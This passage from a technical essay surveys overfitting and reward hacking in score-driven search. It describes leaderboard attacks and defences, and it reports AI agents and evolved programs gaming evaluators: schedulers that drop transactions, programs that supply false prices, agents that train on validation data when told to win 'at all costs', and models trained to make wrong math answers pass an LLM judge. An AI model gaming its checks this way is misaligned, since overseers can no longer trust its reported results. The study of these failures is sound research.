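4. For each example, choose the label that most of the kept lists gave it, and submit the result.

Suppose the leaderboard uses 10,000 labels and the attacker submits 1,000 random lists of labels. The attacker keeps the lists that score at least 50%. There are about 500 of these, and they average 50.4%, so each is slightly more likely to be right than wrong on any given example. Their majority vote is right about 57% of the time, while the best single list would score only about 51.6%. On new data, the attacker still gets half of the labels right.

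These percentages are calculated. The 0.3 above shouldn't be taken literally, because the order √(k/m) leaves out a constant factor, which is about 0.23 for this attack. An attacker can raise the score to about 60% by reversing every list that scored below half and including it in the vote.

Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 12,000 labels, of which 4,000 counted toward the leaderboard. As the number of submissions grew, the leaderboard score became more inflated, while accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed near one half.

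Only the last submission in this attack depends on earlier scores. Cumulative selection can use earlier scores throughout. It starts with one random list of labels, changes a single label in each submission, and keeps the change if the score rises. This is the bit-counting problem with the test labels as the target string. On a test set of 10,000 examples, changing one label moves the score by 0.0001, and Kaggle rounded its scores to 0.00001, so every submission settles one label for certain. If cumulative selection goes through the examples in order, it gains about five percentage points from 1,000 submissions, slightly less than the majority vote. After 10,000 submissions, every label is correct, while the majority vote would be at about 71%.

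### Two defences and their costs

The simplest protection is a second test set that the search never uses. If a developer scores one finished candidate on 10,000 fresh examples, the result is within 1.4 points of the true score with 95% confidence, however long the search was. Kaggle does this by using a private leaderboard for the final ranking. But the second set protects less if people keep consulting it, and it doesn't make the scores that guide the search more reliable.

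Blum and Hardt's defence, the Ladder, restricts those scores by comparing each submission with the participant's best so far. If the new submission is better by more than a margin η, the Ladder releases its score, rounded to a multiple of η. Otherwise it repeats the old best score. Climbing one label at a time fails immediately, because a gain of 0.0001 is far below any sensible margin.

Since scores lie between 0 and 1, there can be only about 1/η improvements, however many submissions there are. A list of when they happened and the new scores describes the whole exchange. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) notes that the Ladder's guarantee depends on this description being short. With a suitable margin η, the error in the reported best score is at most of order (ln(km)/m)^(1/3). Ignoring constants, that is 0.12 for k = 1,000 submissions and m = 10,000 examples,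 and only 0.13 for a million submissions.

The Ladder's main drawback is that participants learn nothing about a submission that fails to clear the margin, including whether it was slightly better or much worse. Small real improvements don't show up until enough of them accumulate. Because the error bound shrinks with the cube root of the number of examples, halving it takes eight times as many examples, compared with four times for candidates fixed in advance. A participant with several accounts also gets several sets of answers, and *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of examples needed under its analysis grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

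Choosing η in advance is awkward, so Blum and Hardt also offer a version that replaces it with a significance test. This version withstood the majority-vote attack in their simulation, but they describe the test as mainly heuristic, and the theorem doesn't cover it. Under the test's formula, correcting one wrong label falls just short of counting as an improvement, but correcting two at once is enough. A hill climber that changes labels in pairs could therefore still overfit the test set, given enough tries.

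Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, propose a reusable holdout that can answer a wider range of questions than whether a classifier is the analyst's best. The analyst can use the training data freely but can reach the holdout data only through an algorithm, Thresholdout. For each question, such as how accurate a classifier is, Thresholdout compares the answer on the training data with the answer on the holdout. If the two are close, it returns the training answer, which reveals almost nothing new about the holdout. If they differ, it returns the holdout answer with random noise added.

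Thresholdout stops responding after a limited number of corrections. Only questions that expose overfitting count toward that limit, so an analyst who rarely overfits can ask a great many. The answers are noisier, however, and the organizer must keep the holdout examples secret, whereas a Kaggle-style competition publishes the examples and hides only their labels.

Blum and Hardt cite a proof that, under a standard assumption about computational hardness, no efficient method can accurately score many more than m² adaptively chosen candidates on a test set of m examples. The Ladder avoids this limit by reporting only the best score so far.

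### Reused benchmarks have held up well

Researchers have reused the same public test sets for years, usually without any such defence, and the resulting overfitting has been much smaller than the worst case. In 2019, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues followed the original procedures to build new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two heavily used image-recognition benchmarks. According to Bertran and colleagues, accuracy was clearly lower on the new sets, but improvements on the old sets mostly carried over. If those improvements had come from overfitting, they should have shrunk or disappeared. Also in 2019, Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final rankings in more than 100 Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

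Blum and Hardt found the same in a Kaggle contest on photo quality, where 200 teams made 1,785 usable submissions, scored on 3,600 public examples. The leading entries did slightly worse on the public examples than on the private ones, but the difference was within the range of chance. Recomputing the leaderboard with the Ladder hardly changed the ranking.

One reason may be that people use test sets more sparingly than the attack does. Blum and Hardt point out that an analyst who checks only whether a new model scores well above the previous best is in effect following the Ladder's rule. Bertran and colleagues give another explanation, which they attribute to Mania and colleagues (2019): competing models tend to make similar predictions. A thousand models that mostly agree provide far fewer opportunities for a high score by chance than a thousand unrelated ones. Feldman and colleagues (2019)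 add that overfitting is harder when each example has many possible labels, as in ImageNet.

### Do automated researchers overfit more?

An AI agent can run experiments around the clock, so the habits that kept human researchers from overfitting a test set might not work for an automated loop. Bertran and colleagues tested this on eight datasets, ranging from census records to language modeling. For up to several hundred rounds per task, an agent based on Claude Opus edited training code, trained models and requested validation scores, without seeing the validation examples. The researchers also checked its models on data not used in the search.

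On all eight datasets, validation and holdout performance stayed close throughout. The researchers then replaced the numerical score with a single bit indicating whether the new model beat the best so far. The agent did as well or slightly better on the holdout data, so it evidently had not needed the fine detail in the scores that the leaderboard attack exploits.

One-bit feedback also gives a usable bound on overfitting. With 50 queries and at most seven improvements, there are about 14 million ways to arrive at the seventh improvement. With 5,000 validation examples, the general formula puts the validation accuracy of the seventh improved model within 4.7 points of its true accuracy. A tighter formula for classification gave margins of 0.6 to 2.5 points, and the researchers observed differences of 0.0 to 1.9 points.

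Their explanation is that good training strategies are short. Another model summarized each of the agent's improvements in at most 32 tokens, and a fresh agent tried to reproduce the improvement from that summary and the training data. The fresh agent came within 5% of the original's validation result, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases. A strategy that fits in 32 tokens can encode little about the peculiarities of thousands of validation examples.

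The same agents overfitted readily when the researchers gave them the validation data itself and told them to maximize validation accuracy "at all costs". At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result. Some agents had trained on the validation examples. Reproduction from a short summary failed at all 38 and at only 6 of the other 64, which makes it a promising test for this kind of cheating.

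These results are reassuring for agents that see only scores, at least with validation sets of 5,000 examples or more. Many search loops use much smaller sets. The agents tested also received a neutral prompt and had no reason to attack the evaluator.

### Scaffolds chosen by luck

Gideoni and colleagues, whose simple baselines were competitive on mathematical bounds, also searched for scaffolds, which are programs that combine several language-model calls to answer a question. The scaffolds used GPT-4.1-nano to answer AIME mathematics questions, with the 2024 competition for validation and the 2025 competition as the test. Running one scaffold on a validation set typically costs $1 to $10, so the searches ran each one on the questions only three times.

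The evolutionary methods ShinkaEvolve and ADAS, as well as independent sampling, all chose scaffolds whose accuracy fell by more than 10% from validation to test. Accuracy fell by only about 5% with majority voting, in which the model answers a question five or ten times and returns the most common answer. Some of the decline is probably due to harder questions in 2025, but the chosen scaffolds lost about twice as much accuracy as majority voting and ended up less accurate than it.

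When Gideoni and colleagues ran the chosen scaffolds ten times on the same validation questions, accuracy was lower than the searches had reported, so the original scores must have included lucky runs. The researchers estimate that reducing the standard deviation of a score to half a point takes about 60 runs per question. A rough calculation from that estimate gives a standard deviation of about 2.2 points with three runs, in which case the best of 50 equally good scaffolds would score about five points too high.

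Independent sampling was affected as much as the evolutionary methods, so the effect was mostly ordinary selection on noise rather than adaptive overfitting. In the repeated evaluation, ShinkaEvolve's scaffold beat the one from independent sampling with a probability of 0.49.

Because more runs for every scaffold would be expensive, Gideoni and colleagues run all of them a few times and then re-evaluate only the top fifth, which costs about half as much as using the larger evaluation for every scaffold. They also compare whole distributions of scores instead of averages. With both changes, independent sampling found a scaffold about as good as majority voting over ten answers. Repeated runs still can't correct for a scaffold that happens to suit the 2024 questions.

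### The validation–test gap on MLE-bench

MLE-bench consists of 75 past Kaggle competitions in which agents write and train models, and earn medals based on where they would have placed among the human entrants. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) studied several search methods on 22 of the competitions, with 24 hours per attempt. The agents scored each solution by five-fold cross-validation. They split the training data into five parts, and for each part, they trained a model on the other four and tested it on that part.

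If Toledo and colleagues had picked each run's final solution by its test score instead of its validation score, the share of runs winning a medal would have risen by 9 to 13 percentage points. This is a large difference, given that the best agent's medal rate was 47.7%. They attribute the gap to systematic overfitting. But picking by test score also benefits from luck on the test set, so some of the gap would exist even if the search hadn't overfitted.

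Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in *AIRA2*, a follow-up on 30 competitions. They first let agents choose their own data splits and report their own scores, as earlier systems had. Performance peaked early and then declined. In the new version, a separate program scored every solution on the same hidden 10% of the labeled data, and the final solution was chosen using another 10% that the search never used.

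The decline disappeared. After 24 hours, the agents' average position was at the 72nd percentile of human entrants, compared with the 57th under self-reported scores. After 72 hours it was the 76th compared with the 56th. (These figures come from the paper's results table, and its text gives slightly smaller gains.)

Solutions chosen on the hidden search data kept improving on the test set as the search went on, which is evidence against overfitting to that data. Choosing the final solution on the untouched data made little difference. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that the earlier decline came from noisy evaluation. A lucky split or a bug could give a poor solution a high score, and the search then built on that solution. In one case, a bug produced perfect validation scores and ended further progress. Their protocol changed several things at once, though, so the experiment doesn't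 separate the effects of luck, bugs and agents gaming their own scores.

When scores were reliable, building on earlier solutions also improved results on the test set. In the comparison run, eight agents started from scratch every time, and the best of their solutions was chosen at the end. After 72 hours, the chosen solution reached the 65th percentile, 11 points below the evolutionary search on the same hardware.

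More recent agents also still gain from longer runs. *Pro² Agent* (2026) reports medals in 76% of all 75 competitions, with a 48-hour budget and a single run of each. Like the official leaderboard, its comparison excludes submissions that used feedback from the test set. Hambardzumyan and colleagues warn that true overfitting may still become a problem as agents get more compute.

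## Does the true objective keep rising with the score?

A larger test set reduces chance errors, but it cannot correct an evaluator that rewards the wrong thing. A program that gets a high score by skipping most of its work will score as well on a thousand test cases as on three. Selection may still improve the true objective for a while, because good programs usually score well too. Whether that continues depends on how closely the score follows the true objective among the candidates the search has reached by then.

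### The scheduler that skipped its transactions

One task in Oved and colleagues' comparisons of OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve was to write a program that orders transactions to minimize the makespan, the time the whole schedule takes. The evaluator gave each program three workloads of 100 transactions and scored it by 10^6/(1 + makespan). It checked that each schedule was a valid ordering of the transactions it contained, but not that it contained all 100, so a program could raise its score by leaving some out. The table shows the best program from 40 runs of each loop.

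| Loop | Best score | Makespan | Transactions scheduled |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 4,386 | 227 | 300 of 300 |
| OpenEvolve | 4,973 | About 200 | About 255 of 300 |
| AdaEvolve | 21,277 | 46 | 3 of 300 |

In two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs, the program scheduled one transaction per workload and skipped the other 99. OpenEvolve's program was harder to spot because it completed two workloads and dropped about 45 transactions from the third.

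For the token-matched comparison, Oved and colleagues re-ran the programs and counted the transactions. In three of the 120 runs, the winning program failed this check. None came from EvoX, so the third was presumably OpenEvolve's. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the exploit, and more than a third of all candidates reached its score.

Before the audit, AdaEvolve's best score was 5.06 times that of independent sampling. The ratio was the same whether the researchers matched the number of proposals or the number of tokens, because AdaEvolve had found the exploit early and with few tokens. When they counted only programs that scheduled every transaction, the ratio fell to 1.02. OpenEvolve's ratio fell from 1.14 to 1.02. EvoX's stayed at 1.04, which was the lowest of the three before invalid programs were excluded and the highest afterward.

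### Inheritance or the number of attempts?

Oved and colleagues argue that a study with one or three runs would rarely have found these programs. If two of 40 AdaEvolve runs contain the exploit, a random sample of three runs has a 15% chance of including at least one of them, and a random sample of 20 has a 76% chance.

But the comparison pool of independent samples also contained 8,000 programs, as many as AdaEvolve proposed in its 40 runs. If the ratio of 5.06 comes from unaudited scores on both sides, the best independent sample scored about 4,200, so none of the 8,000 can have used the one-transaction trick. Some may have dropped a few transactions, but the researchers don't report how many did.

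EvoX also builds on earlier programs, yet all forty of its winners scheduled every transaction, so inheritance does not always lead to the exploit. This could be luck, since all forty runs would avoid the exploit about 22% of the time if EvoX had the same risk per run as the other two loops (three in 80). On PRISM, the server-scheduling task, all three loops, including EvoX, would have returned a program that failed most requests if a separate check had not excluded such programs. The model may also matter, since none of the 118 winners that the researchers checked from runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash skipped a transaction.

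The number of attempts probably affects whether a search finds the exploit, while inheritance explains how the exploit filled the top 69 places. In a single batch, an auditor can remove an exploit and return the next-best sample. But Oved and colleagues had to drop the three affected runs because the exploit filled the upper part of each archive. An audit after the run cannot recover the programs without the exploit that the loop might have written from a different parent.

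Inheritance could also have helped the loops find the exploit. Leaving out a transaction can shorten the schedule, so the evaluator may reward partial cheating, as in the version of the earlier four-change example where every change raises the score. OpenEvolve's program, with 45 transactions missing, could be an intermediate step. But AdaEvolve found its exploit so early that a single edit may have produced it.

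The evaluators for circle packing and the Heilbronn problem check the output itself, and the audit found no exploits among their 240 winners. On Cloudcast, the data-transfer task, the simulator calculated a plan's cost from network prices that the program supplied. Re-running a program that supplied false prices gave the same false cost, so the researchers had to compare its prices with those of the real network to detect the exploit.

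### How a good evaluator can become misleading

The model with normally distributed variation shows what the true objective needs in order to keep rising. If the best of n children becomes the next parent, the true objective changes in that generation by an average of

true gain = i × ρ × σ

where i is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws (2.51 for 100 children), σ is the spread of true values among the children, and ρ is the correlation between their scores and their true values. The evaluator doesn't have to be perfect. If ρ stays at 0.7, the true objective keeps rising at 70% of the rate that a perfect evaluator would give.

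Best-of-n depends only on the correlation between score and true objective in the base distribution, while a loop depends on a new correlation in each generation, among the children of an already selected parent. Suppose the correlation starts at 0.8 and falls by 0.2 each generation as the search reaches candidates that the evaluator scores less accurately. With 100 children per generation, the score rises steadily. The true objective peaks at 5.0σ after four generations, is back where it started after nine, and is 2.5σ below that after ten. This hypothetical example has the same rise and fall as Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve. A loop can produce that rise and fall in far fewer draws because it moves further from its starting point with every generation.

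In *Evolving Semantic Indexes for Generative Retrieval*, Nian, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used a loop to improve a search engine in which a language model answers each query by generating the code of a relevant document. Training the intended model, which has a billion parameters, takes five hours per candidate, so the loop scored each candidate by training a model with about a million parameters, which takes 20 minutes. The score was the percentage of relevant documents that appeared in the small model's top 100 results, and the true objective was the same measure for the large model. The score and the true objective were correlated for one part of the system but not for another.

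| What the loop could change | Score (small model) | True objective (large model) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting program) | 52.31 | 85.82 |
| How documents get their codes | 64.39 | 90.57 |
| The model's training objective | 53.80 | 84.46 |
| The whole system | 62.85 | 76.12 |

Twenty-one programs for assigning codes ranked similarly on the small and large models, with a correlation of 0.90. But when the loop could change the training objective, all five evolved programs the researchers tested raised the score and lowered the true objective. Among those five, higher scores tended to go with worse true results (a correlation of −0.80), though five programs are too few to establish a trend.

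Nian and colleagues suggest that both models benefit from well-organized document codes, whereas a training objective that suits a tiny model may not suit a large one. A developer who had checked the evaluator only on the document codes would have had good reason to trust it, but would then have lost almost ten points by letting the loop edit the whole system. The researchers evaluated the large model only on the starting program and the chosen ones, not in every generation, so the true objective may have risen before it fell. The searches also had different budgets and starting points.

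The true objective can fall while the score keeps rising. In *Janus*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an evaluator to predict the brightness of variants of a fluorescent protein, using sequences close to the natural one. They then left the evaluator unchanged while a search selected sequences based on its predictions. As the selected sequences moved away from the training data, their predicted brightness rose to about 5.6 while their measured brightness fell to about 2.9.

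### Language models as judges of their own revisions

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration using college application essays. One copy of a language model, the judge, scored an essay and suggested improvements, and another copy, the author, rewrote it. They repeated this five times. The researchers started from 23 essays by human applicants and tested four amounts of visible history, which gave 92 sequences of drafts per model. Three people scored each draft using the judge's criteria, and none of them saw two drafts from the same sequence.

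With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human readers gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the human ones and stayed high, while the human scores fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising only in grammar and punctuation. On depth, detail and style, the human scores levelled off after one revision or later declined.

A second copy of GPT-3.5 that saw only one draft at a time gave scores close to the human ones, so the model could judge an essay reasonably well when it had not taken part in the revisions. The gap between the judge's scores and the human scores was clear when the author and judge saw the same number of earlier drafts, but too small to rule out chance when they saw different numbers. Pan and colleagues suggest that shared context leads the two copies to misread the criteria in the same way.

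GPT-4 had a smaller gap, and its human scores were rising again by the end. Both models are now old, so the result is better evidence that such a gap can occur than of how large it is today. The loop always continued from the latest draft without selecting among drafts, so the judge influenced the essays only through its comments and scores.

A more recent paper, *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), trained the model itself. It used a judge that marked answers to grade-school math problems without seeing the correct ones. Training a 4-billion-parameter model to satisfy this judge raised the share of answers the judge accepted from 71.6% to 93.8%, while the share that were correct went from 20.9% to 20.2%.

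The model had become better at making wrong answers look right. After one round of training, the original judge accepted 89% of the model's wrong answers, up from 65%. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the rate rose from 44% to 93%. When the same training used a check against the correct answers instead of the judge, accuracy rose by three percentage points and the judge's acceptance rate hardly changed. The inflation therefore probably came from training against the judge, rather than from the training method or the data.

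In a longer test on 128 questions, the acceptance rate stayed near 90% over five rounds, and accuracy showed no clear change. Most of the inflation came in the first round. Repeated training did not close the gap between acceptance rate and accuracy, but the test does not show the gap growing with each round.

Quality can fall over several rounds without the model exploiting its judge. Kim (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, had Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite convert images of tables into web-page code, judge the result, and revise it seven times. The true objective was similarity to the correct table on a scale from 0 to 1. Average similarity fell from 0.792 to 0.772 on 476 financial tables and stayed about the same on 272 tables from other kinds of documents.

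When Kim removed the judge's comments and told the model only to improve its previous answer, quality fell by as much as it had with them on the 99 financial tables that both versions completed. Rewriting alone was enough to cause the decline, because the model tended to replace correct layouts with ones it was used to producing. The size of the effect is uncertain, because later reruns did not reproduce the average decline from an earlier 100-table experiment without feedback.

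The judge was also poor at choosing among the eight versions. It gave the same score to 49% of pairs of different outputs on the financial tables and 38% on the other dataset. Compared with the first version of each financial table, the best version was on average 0.019 better, the judge's choice was 0.006 to 0.018 worse, depending on how Kim broke ties, and a random choice was 0.014 worse. On the other dataset, the judge recovered at most 28% of the possible gain. A stricter rule, which replaced the current version only if a new one scored at least 20 points higher out of 100, recovered 44.5% there but still did not help on the financial tables. Scores this uninformative leave the search close to a neutral process, with little pressure toward either good or bad outputs.

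In *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) Approach To Explore Better Explanation* (2025), a system revised its advice to Japanese rice growers ten times. A language model's scores for the advice rose from 4.78 to 6.21 by the fourth revision, then fell to 5.18 by the tenth. Crop scientists' scores also rose and then fell. In a case like this, keeping the highest-scoring version would avoid much of the late decline. Doing so would not have helped with Pan and colleagues' GPT-3.5 essays, because the judge's scores stayed high when the human scores fell.

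### Why a refreshed evaluator is different

A fixed evaluator makes the same mistakes in every generation, so a parent that benefits from one of them keeps its inflated score. Refreshing the evaluator means retraining it on true judgments of the current candidates. Many of these candidates exploit the same mistake, so the new evaluator can learn to score them lower, and the parent loses its false advantage.

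In the earlier example, suppose retraining the judge after every second generation restores the correlation to 0.8. The true objective would then be 17.6σ above its starting point after ten generations, rather than 2.5σ below it. The new judgments have to come from the true objective or something close to it, because retraining a judge on its own scores would repeat its mistakes.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested refreshing in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a reward model on people's comparisons of answers, then trains a language model to score well on it. The iterated version repeats this, using the newly trained language model to write the answers for the next set of comparisons. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a larger "gold" reward model replaced people and defined the true objective. The language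 model had 410 million parameters, the reward models 70 or 160 million, and the gold model 7 billion. Each method ran for four rounds, usually with eight repeats.

In the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero once the model had moved about 200 nats from its starting point. When the researchers refreshed the reward model and restarted the language model from its original version each round, the gold score in the fourth round stayed positive even at high divergence. The gap between the proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round. The gains became small after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four.

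Training each reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked best. This gives later reward models more data, which by itself reduces overoptimization. But training on only the latest comparisons also prevented the collapse, with the same amount of data as in the first round. So part of the benefit came from comparing the kind of answers the language model was now producing.

A refreshed evaluator can still fail between updates. Even in the fourth round, the proxy and gold models' scores grew further apart once the language model had moved well beyond the answers in the latest comparisons. Researchers can also get a judgment from the gold model whenever they want, while human judges are slower and less consistent. If human judges miss a flaw, retraining on their judgments won't remove it.

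### Where each round should start

Wolf and colleagues also compared three starting points for each round: the original language model, the model from the end of the previous round, and a mixture of the weights from the start and end of the previous round. Restarting from the original was the most robust. Models that continued from the previous round did not recover once they had overoptimized, and their average gold score was zero or lower in the third and fourth rounds. Mixing the weights gave steady improvement on average, but the worst cases did not recover.

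A better reward model does not immediately undo what the language model has learned. Long training had also made the continuing model's answers less varied, so it had fewer alternatives to learn from. Restarting removes both the bad habits and any useful ones. The researchers note that this limits how much continued training could achieve, and suspect that mixing might catch up with more rounds or larger reward models.

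Restarting also means that the language model inherits nothing from the previous round, so improvements carry forward only through the reward model and its data. Because each round starts from the same original model, divergence from that model does not build up over rounds. The result supports refreshing the evaluator, but it does not show that selection can safely accumulate over many generations if the evaluator improves along the way.

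Liu and colleagues still build new candidates from earlier ones, but they control which candidates can become parents. In Janus, language models write both the candidate programs and lightweight evaluators that predict how well the programs will do. The predictions decide only which candidates get a real evaluation, which takes more resources, and no program becomes a parent until it has passed one. Janus then uses the real results to refit the evaluators and re-score the candidates still waiting. A bad prediction can waste a real evaluation or leave a good program waiting, but an exploit of the lightweight evaluator cannot spread through later generations.

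On five scientific and engineering tasks, Janus finished with better programs than a matched loop that evolved only the programs. On average, it reached 99% of that loop's final improvement with 59% fewer real evaluations. But Janus still depends on a sound real evaluation. If its validity test had the same gap as the transaction scheduler's, Janus would accept the exploit as a real result.

### The missing comparison

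None of these studies measures the true objective for a loop and best-of-n at equal compute and equal score. Oved and colleagues come closest, since they gave both methods the same number of tokens and audited both with the same code. But their audit removes invalid programs and then compares the best valid scores, so it doesn't show whether a loop's program is more likely to be an exploit than an independent sample with the same score. Hambardzumyan and colleagues compared test results for a loop and for repeated fresh starts on the same hardware, but the two methods also reached different scores.

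Comparing the two methods at equal token use would show which gives the better result. Comparing them at equal scores as well would show whether the way a search reached a score affects how far that score can be trusted. If the scores differed, cumulative selection could show more overoptimization just because it had pushed the score higher. An experiment could save the best candidate at regular intervals in many runs of each method, pair candidates from the two methods that have equal token use and equal scores, and measure the true objective for both. Either method could do better, depending on whether the steps toward an exploit raise or lower the score.
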